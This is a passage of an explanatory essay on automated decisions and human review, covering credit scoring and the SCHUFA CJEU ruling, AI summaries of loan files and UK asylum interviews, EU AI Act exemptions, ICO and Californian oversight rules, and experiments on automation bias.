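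A bank's records have borderline cases as well. Suppose the 120 defaulters all fell at least 90 days behind, and another 40 of the 1,000 borrowers fell 60 days behind but then caught up. If the developers count those 40 as defaulters too, the score rises from 12% to 16%. With R at 1,500 and D at 9,000, the cut-off is 14.3%, so the applicant gets the loan under the narrow definition but not under the broad one. If the committee knew about the broad definition, it could lower D, since people who catch up cost the bank far less. With D at 7,000, the cut-off would be 17.6%, and she would get the loan. Separating probabilities from values works here only if the people who choose the values know which definition of default the probability is based on.

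Sometimes the recorded outcome is not the one people care about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) calls this *label bias*. Developers want to predict crime but have records of arrests, or want to predict medical need but have records of spending. Giving a model more inputs generally improves its predictions of the recorded outcome, but the paper shows, mathematically and with data, that it can worsen predictions of the true outcome.

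Suppose one of the bank's two payment systems often fails to collect instalments and records the borrower as having defaulted. A developer who adds "payment system" to the inputs will get better forecasts of recorded defaults and worse forecasts of who is able to repay. The usual tests compare forecasts with the records, so a developer who cared only about those tests would see an improvement and keep the change.

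Values can also enter through the loss that training minimises. A developer who thinks that missed defaults are the worse mistake might count each default nine times, as if 1,080 borrowers had defaulted and 880 had repaid. The applicant's score would then be 1,080 / 1,960, or 55%. If the bank refused everyone above 50%, it would refuse the same groups of borrowers as it does with the original scores and a cut-off of 10%. The 50% cut-off would look neutral because the bank would seem to be refusing people who would probably default, but 88 out of 100 people in the applicant's group would repay.

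*The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that a model's number has meaning only relative to a loss, a population, the available information and a use. The population is easy to overlook. The bank's 1,000 borrowers include only people whose loans it approved. If officers used to refuse most applicants with a late payment but made exceptions for those with a good explanation, 12% is the default rate for those exceptions. An applicant without a good explanation may be a worse risk.

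People must also decide whether a model predicts well enough to use, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's arguments to that question. It considers the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, and their predictions were poor. If people wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, they may miss out on more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude that outcomes are easy to predict, they may expect too much of algorithms, harm the people a policy should help and waste public money. Weighing these mistakes against each other requires value judgements, even though the contest involved no decisions about the families.

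Separating probabilities from values still seems good practice. A bank can avoid the problem with the loss by requiring developers to report plain frequencies, so that all the costs go into R and D, where a committee can see and debate them. It is harder to keep values out of the definition of default, because no neutral definition exists, but developers can at least tell the committee which one they used. The committee is much less likely to be told when the score comes from another company.

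### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA argued in *OQ v Land Hessen* that the agency supplied a probability and its clients decided what to do with it. This defence was close to Jeffrey's view of science.

SCHUFA calculates scores by assuming that people will behave like others with similar characteristics. After a lender refused OQ a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. Higher scores are better, so this corresponds to roughly a 14% chance that she would not pay.

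OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The company's defence had some basis. If SCHUFA's figure worked like the bank's, a lender with a cut-off of 10% would refuse OQ and a lender with a cut-off of 25% would accept her, so the lender's values could change the outcome. But the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Wiesbaden court worried that OQ could not get this information from either company if only the lender counted as making the decision.

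In December 2023 the CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection, and that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies get round Article 22. It went through the article's three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so this was not in dispute.
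- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Since banks nearly always refused people with low scores, the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

The CJEU therefore held that a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. An agency may then produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as authorisation by law. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law validly authorised them, which that court seriously doubted.

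*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse. The score still counted as a solely automated decision, even though a person came between it and the refusal, as at step six of the loan example.

A well-chosen cut-off may therefore not keep the decision in human hands. Suppose a committee thinks hard about R and D, sets the cut-off at 10% and applies it without exceptions. The committee's values determine the cut-off, but after that the score alone determines which side of it an applicant is on. A bank that follows the formula perfectly draws on the score as strongly as it could, so the clearest division between human values and machine probabilities is also the one most likely to turn the score into a decision under Article 22. The CJEU left open the possibility that the lender's refusal is also a decision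 under the article, in which case there would be two decisions about the same loan.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The facts before the court were extreme, so it did not need to say how much reliance is enough when, for example, a bank refuses only 70% of people with low scores, or feeds the agency's score into its own model along with nine other inputs. The judgment also describes the score as having a "determining role", which could be a stricter test than whether the bank draws strongly on it.

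In Verfassungsblog, Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be hard to apply. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. Yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how banks, landlords, employers or insurers will use the score. He suggests, as one solution, treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of their use. This would be much simpler, though it would stretch the word "decision" to cover scores that nobody has acted on. A duty to explain every score could achieve the same thing without calling them all decisions.

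Later rulings have mostly dealt with explanation and proof. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) describes a 2025 ruling in which the EU court held that people must be able to understand how a system used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result can be enough, but providing a complex formula is not. A company can't cite trade secrets to withhold everything. If it has real secrets to protect, a regulator or court must weigh them against the person's rights.

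OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour in late 2025, about seven years after her first complaint. SCHUFA had to explain which factors and weights produced her score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. A summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland says that general information was not enough and that the commissioner had to act against SCHUFA, though he could choose how. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports another case, in which the regional court in Bremen awarded 1,000 euros to a man whose score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance.

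On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases on the burden of proof. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted the main criteria in its scores. The federal court overturned those judgments because, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains, the Dresden court had never established whether the scores had substantially influenced any contract. People have no right to this kind of explanation unless the score had such an influence.

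The federal court also made it much easier to prove that a score influenced a decision. A person only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the decision depended substantially on the score, although SCHUFA can try to rebut this. This helps applicants because they rarely know what happens inside a bank. If the woman's bank had bought her score from SCHUFA, her refusal letter two days later would probably be enough. But the court's presumption does not establish how much a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision.

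*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary whose title means "transparency only when it hurts", approves of the presumption but objects that people can demand an explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Anyone may still ask what data SCHUFA holds about them and correct a wrong entry before it harms them, but they can't use this right to find out how much one late payment counts until somebody has turned them down. An amendment to Germany's data protection law, meant to make credit scoring more transparent, may have improved matters. It was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt heute zu Transparenz beim alten Schufa-Score* (2026).

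## Summaries, rankings and filters that reach the person first

The CJEU could treat SCHUFA's score as a decision because lenders nearly always refused applicants with low scores. That test is hard to apply to a summary, which has no high or low value to compare with the outcome. Yet a program that summarises files can change who gets a loan without scoring anyone or recommending anything, because the loan officer works from the summary.

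### Forty pages on one

Suppose the bank starts asking applicants to explain late payments. The woman sends a letter from her employer confirming that it paid her wages a month late. Her file is now 40 pages long, with the letter on page 31, and a language model condenses it to one page for the loan officer. The summary gives her income, her job and the date of her late payment. Every sentence in it is true, but it doesn't mention the letter.

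The officer would have excused a late payment that was an employer's fault. Instead he refuses the loan, and he can truthfully say that he considered everything on the page. If the model had wrongly written that she paid late twice, he could have caught the mistake by checking the credit file. But he can't tell from a summary what it leaves out, so to catch a missing letter he would have to look through the whole file for every applicant, and the summary would then save him very little time.

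The omission may come from the wording of the prompt. A model asked to summarise "evidence relevant to credit risk" might drop the letter, since an excuse doesn't change the fact that the payment was late. A model asked to summarise "the applicant's circumstances" might keep it. The wording can therefore affect lending policy, probably without the prompt's writer realising it.

In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous writer who builds AI tools in government, points out that several summaries of the same material can all be correct and still lean in different directions, and that the early steps of a process set the scope of the "final" decision. The essay's example is a public consultation, where somebody has to sort the responses into themes before anyone chooses a policy, and different themes could make different policies look reasonable.

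Two officials who read the same responses might reach different conclusions, so the essay doesn't treat every changed outcome as a loss of human control. Automated summaries do change the spread of outcomes. Ten loan officers summarising their own files would probably overlook different letters, and an applicant who was unlucky with one might do better with another. A single model summarising every file may overlook the same kind of letter each time.

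Order can matter even if nothing is missing. The summary might mention the letter in its last line, long after the words "high risk". Or the software might sort the officer's forty files by score, so that he reaches the woman's file at the end of the afternoon, with only two minutes left for it.

A filter can act even before a person applies. If the bank's website estimates each visitor's risk and tells some that they are unlikely to qualify, many of them will never apply. The officer can't review those cases, and a regulator can't count them as refusals, because no files exist.

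### Experiments on order, summaries and drafts

The best-known experiments on the order of search results predate current AI. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, reported in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015). Participants looked up election candidates on a search engine whose results favoured one candidate, the other or neither. Biased rankings could shift their preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

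Abeer Alessa and colleagues (2025) compared people who read product reviews with people who read a language model's summaries of them. In this small experiment with 70 participants, those who read the summaries were 32% more likely to say they would buy the product, although nobody had asked the model to sell anything. The size of the effect may differ for loan officers, who have more training than shoppers and more reason to be careful.

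Drafts can have a similar influence. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about political and social questions, some with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes of the people who received them moved towards it. Most of them didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it made no difference. But the experiments measured opinions, so the results may not apply to an official who edits a draft refusal and has a file to check it against.

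### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has tested AI summaries on real cases. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases of testing in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 who worked without it. Across both phases, the participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

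The officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review each transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld similar proportions, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected their quality. None of the 11 users it interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced them.

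This is weak evidence about what happens when a summary leaves something out. Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot measured only the effect of summaries that had passed inspection. The interviews don't provide the missing evidence, because officials can't report the influence of a fact they overlooked. The survey had only 26 respondents, of whom about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

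The Home Office says that the tool does not and cannot replace any part of the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) adds that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. If they do, they should find whatever the summary omits.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript. In his view, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because people can read a long document faster once they know the outline, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation recorded only how long officials took and not which pages they read, so it can't distinguish faster reading from skipping. The designers also left out references to the transcript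 to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence in the summary had to search for its source.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers read the tool's text before deciding, so it shapes what they see, and that a human signature at the end doesn't prevent this. They make the same objection to a second tool, which searches and summarises policy information about claimants' countries. They add that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original material.

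*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the summarisation tool since April 2026. The group identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the best current models. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but the tool would still have to select which parts of a person's account of persecution to include.

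Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first check. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or about 15% of the sample. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between 10% and 20%. The Open Rights Group contrasts this with the 9% in the pilot, but the specialists may have used different criteria, so it's hard to tell whether the tool got worse. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If the tool produced one for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the group estimates for those months, the specialists checked about 0.3%.

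The specialists score each summary on relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts from the interview. But Illingworth found that a low relevance score can't fail a summary, which is an odd gap in the criteria. A summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for consistency. The bank's one-page summary would probably pass, because it introduces the applicant well enough and contradicts nothing in her file. A strict examiner might still call it useless without the letter, though the form doesn't require this.

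Claimants are the people most likely to notice an omission in the summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that it used AI. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It found that the average number of decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The minutes saved on transcripts have not yet produced faster decisions overall, though the tools may not have caused the slowdown, since staffing or policy may also have changed. In October 2026 the inspector of borders and immigration was considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum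 Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it would publish updated evaluations.

A claimant's appeal may involve a second summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence and list the issues in dispute, but not for analysis. The courts service says that the AI plays no part in weighing evidence or arguments. Even if that is true of the issues on the list, the judge may not weigh an issue that the list leaves out.

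### Whether summarising is exempt from the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists examining asylum applications and assessing credit as high-risk uses, though the Act doesn't govern British asylum decisions. Systems that don't materially influence the outcome can be exempt, but they must meet at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. The table applies these conditions to the bank.

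| Condition | A tool that might qualify | The one-page summary |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing documents in fixed folders | Probably not, because it selects facts |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Correcting the grammar of an officer's own summary | No, because no person has summarised the file |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging refusals that differ from earlier ones, for a person to review | No, because it comes before the decision |
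| Preparatory task | Finding the bank's guidance on late payments | Doubtful, because it concerns one applicant's case |

The last condition gives the bank its strongest argument. The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples of preparatory tasks, and the bank could call summarising a form of processing. The summary also makes no recommendation. But the Commission would limit this exemption to general input, and its example is a tool that finds relevant laws and guidelines without analysing the case. A March 2026 legal opinion for the Open Rights Group drew a similar distinction about the asylum tools. The Electronic Immigration Network quotes the opinion's finding that both tools create new text rather than "simply indexing or organising" existing information.

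The Commission's example of a narrow procedural task is closer to the loan file. Software that handles visa applications may scan documents, convert them to text and sort them into folders such as "travel itinerary". It may not hide documents, filter them out or label anything as "useful" or "less useful". A model that selects one page of facts has in effect labelled the rest less useful, and the officer can't see those labels, although the bank could argue that the summary hides nothing because the letter is still on page 31.

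The essay by benjosaur gives a simpler test that fits these examples fairly well. Automating a step may leave people's freedom intact if there was only one correct way for them to do that step. Converting a scanned letter into text meets this test, apart from errors, but choosing one page out of forty doesn't, because people could correctly choose different pages.

A system that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their economic situation. Calling the applicant's income "irregular" in a summary would probably count as profiling, but listing her monthly income might not.

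Under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so the bank can't solve the problem by buying the summariser separately from its scoring model. A provider also can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to take part, because that doesn't change what the system is for. The Home Office's main defence of its tool would therefore carry little weight under them.

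On these general criteria, a tool that summarises loan files for the officers who decide on them looks high-risk. But providers make the first assessment themselves, and some will no doubt conclude the opposite. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July. The final version will not be binding either. The Commission can also change the four conditions through secondary legislation, and has time to do so before the duties for these systems begin in December 2027.

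### A queue that rejects nobody

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a humanitarian aid model that ranks households by how strong their claim to help is, based on people's judgements about who should come first. Under its rules, the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak's slogan is that the machine executes while a person judges, which is close to a ban on machine judgement.

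People set the weights the model gives to different criteria, and they can veto its choices. They can also ask why a household ranks where it does, because the model is small and its weights are readable. Nowak has so far trained it only on an artificial population, so nobody knows how well it would rank real households.

He argues that ranking by hand is no longer possible at this scale. In 2025, official development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1%, and humanitarian appeals raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested.

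A shortage of money also makes the rule less protective than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 households apply and the budget covers 300. A reviewer starts at the top of the queue and approves three out of every four, so the money runs out at the 400th household. The remaining 600 get nothing, although neither the system nor the reviewer has rejected them. The budget and the reviewer's strictness determine how many households are reviewed, and the model's ranking alone determines which ones.

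The reviewer can remove households that the model ranked too high, but he never sees the ones it ranked too low. Nowak reports that, in a rural evaluation, a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest people missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's geographic alternatives would have done worse, missing between 55% and 67%. But if this queue had a similar error rate, many of the neediest households would be ranked below 400th place, where human review does nothing for them.

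Nowak doesn't regard human oversight as a guarantee, and the rule does prevent one bad outcome, an automatic refusal that no person has looked at. An aid organisation could also protect the people at the end of the queue by having reviewers read a random sample of their files. If they read 50 of the last 600 files and found 10 households that should have been near the top, there would probably be about 120 such households among the 600, and somebody would need to correct the ranking before the money ran out. The organisation could also set a date on which a named person closes the queue and tells everyone left in it that they will not receive help. The news would be unwelcome, but it would give those households a decision to appeal against, which they don't have while they are still waiting.

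## What human reviewers do with a machine's output

A person who reviews a machine's recommendation can still prevent a bad refusal if he examines the case and has the power to change the result. The loan officer at step six has that power, but it is harder to know whether he examines the case, because the bank's records look the same whether or not he read the file before pressing "confirm".

### What the law asks of a reviewer

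The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

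The list is not exhaustive, and a reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. If a manager spot-checks ten refusals in a hundred, the other ninety have no meaningful human involvement. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an HR manager looks at data from a clocking-in system before he warns an employee about lateness. In its example of a decision without meaningful involvement, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

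The ICO must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

California's regulations on automated decisions, which cover lending, apply only when a business uses a system's output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that, for human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. The agency's board adopted the regulations in July 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with them.

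An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. That wording would probably have included the loan officer's screen, however carefully he read it. After public comments, the agency narrowed the definition to make it simpler for businesses and closer to the law elsewhere. It says it may return to the question.

The British and Californian tests differ over what the reviewer has to read. The ICO asks him to consider the factors behind the decision, while California asks for any other information relevant to making or changing it. The summary left out the employer's letter on page 31 of the applicant's file, so the letter was not a factor behind the decision. An officer who carefully considered everything in his one-page summary might therefore pass the British test but fail the Californian one, although the ICO could reply that its list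 is open-ended.

Neither test sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum number of changed decisions. This seems right, since an officer who agrees with forty good recommendations has done nothing wrong. But it means regulators must rely on what organisations report about themselves. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment published with the draft, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs and 2% report no oversight. The assessment also says that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", which it treats as a sign that people are still involved in many of them.

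The ICO's own research on recruitment, for which it spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, gives less reason for confidence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", and adds that they do not realise it.

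### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives European banks a reason to involve an officer in decisions, but National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that routinely approving whatever the system recommends is unlikely to be enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, a change that would make it easier to take loan officers out of lending decisions. The GDPR has an exception that lets a bank refuse an applicant automatically if the automation is necessary for a contract. At present, the applicant can object that it wasn't necessary because a loan officer could have decided. The proposal would remove that objection by allowing the automated decision even where a human could have made it.

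National governments seem to have rejected the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. The Council, where the governments meet, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's GDPR amendments and does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Commission's version could still return in the negotiations, but the existing article applies for now.

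### Experiments with bad advice

All these rules rely on a competent person with time and authority to notice when a machine is wrong. Researchers have tested whether professionals do notice by deliberately giving them bad recommendations.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. The advice came either from a generic system that discriminated or from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was discriminatory. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had some effect.

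If banks work the same way, the manager who chose the system has more influence over discrimination than the people who review its output, even though that manager may never see an application.

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged the likely causes. Without help they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some participants also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray marked with the areas that had influenced the model. This could have shown them that the biased model was relying on the wrong areas, but it did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

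*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

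Both groups in the Pakistani trial had advice, so part of the gap between them comes from help that the second group didn't get. The trial therefore can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. The American experiment allows that comparison because it measured what people did without any advice. The planted errors also don't show how often a current model would make such mistakes. A better model would make fewer, but reviewers who almost never see an error may get worse at spotting one.

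Reviewers don't always follow the machine. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether he will miss his court date or commit a new offence before trial. The judge saw the score and a recommendation in some cases but not in others. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) reports that showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

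A later analysis of 1,891 cases from the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail. Those decisions would have been less accurate if the algorithm had made them alone. An experienced judge may treat a score as one opinion among several, particularly if he has decided such cases for years without one, whereas the loan officer has always worked with a score.

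### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before banks used machine-learning models. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments. Students with the computer often missed problems that it failed to report. When it gave a wrong recommendation, many followed it, even though the other instruments contradicted it and the students knew that those instruments were reliable.

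Agreement alone is not evidence of bias. If a program is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, the officer does better by following the program when he has no other evidence. He shows bias only when he has other evidence, such as a letter from an employer, and follows the program anyway.

Experience helps reviewers, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

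| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, experience made hardly any difference to accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced but still got most of the images wrong. An employer who judged its reviewers by their results when the suggestions were correct would not find out which of them could catch a mistake.

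The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to be supplied in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is easy to provide, which may be why it is a popular remedy. But the Pakistani doctors had received much more than a warning, and the wrong advice still worsened their performance.

### Too little time

A reviewer without automation bias may still follow the machine because he has no time to check its output. A loan officer with four hours to review 40 files has six minutes for each. If a file is 40 pages long, he has nine seconds a page and no time left to think or telephone anyone. He could read a few files properly, but only by confirming the machine's output on others without reading them.

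The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna considered acceptable for it, and doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Cigna objected that the process was simple sorting, involved no AI and took place after patients had received treatment.

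The doctors were there to supply medical judgement, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Cigna may well be right that the program was simple, but a simple program lacks that judgement. The short time alone would make the review fail the ICO's test, because a doctor can't open the file that quickly and so can't take the relevant factors into account.

### Too little information

More time would have helped the officer with the one-page summary only if he had used it to open the full file. A reviewer who has only the information the machine used, and is worse at statistical analysis, can add little. He can notice an obvious error, such as an income of 60,000 euros a month, but he has no particular reason to prefer his own view on whether 12% is too high.

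Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI had no access to the history. On average, the history improved the radiologists' diagnoses but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists sometimes gave the predictions too little weight, and treated the AI's reading of an image as if it were independent of their own.

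That study suggests that before paying an officer to review a score, the bank should ask what he will know that the model doesn't. At the moment he knows nothing more, but if he telephoned applicants he would know why they had paid late, and the review would have a purpose. An officer could meet the ICO's criterion about understanding the system's logic without learning anything new about the woman.

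### Incentives and nH Predict

Even a reviewer with enough time and information may find it safer to agree with the machine. A loan officer who overrides a refusal can be blamed if the borrower defaults, but nobody will know if he confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a similar pattern among bail judges in Kentucky. When a recommendation supported a lenient decision, judges became more lenient in borderline cases, apparently because the recommendation would shield them from blame if the defendant went on to commit a crime.

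Employers can further discourage staff from disagreeing with a program. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. For an estimate of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Staff could say that a patient needed another week, but it would count against their target.

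The families of two patients who had died sued in the same month. According to the complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, Mr Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. The complaint alleges that nH Predict overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors, and that employees who departed from its estimates faced discipline.

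The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the complaint's own figures only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and they presumably have the strongest cases. If 20 people out of 10,000 appeal and 18 win, that reveals little about the other 9,980. The low appeal rate is also troubling because the review before the refusal is the only one nearly all patients get.

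UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that medical directors decide using the government's coverage criteria and the terms of the plan. This would put the medical directors in the same position as the loan officer. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not rule on whether they or the program had actually made them.

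If the reporting is accurate, the medical directors could have met several of the ICO's criteria on paper. They had authority, medical training and the power to change the outcome, but the staff who prepared the cases had a reason to make them fit the estimate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, adequate knowledge, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The British and Californian tests cover the first two reasonably well, but they don't cover whether a reviewer will suffer for disagreeing, although a regulator could easily request the performance targets. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override the system.

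### When the formula is better than the reviewer

In an older body of research, the problem is that reviewers don't follow the machine, rather than the deference that has seemed to be the problem so far.

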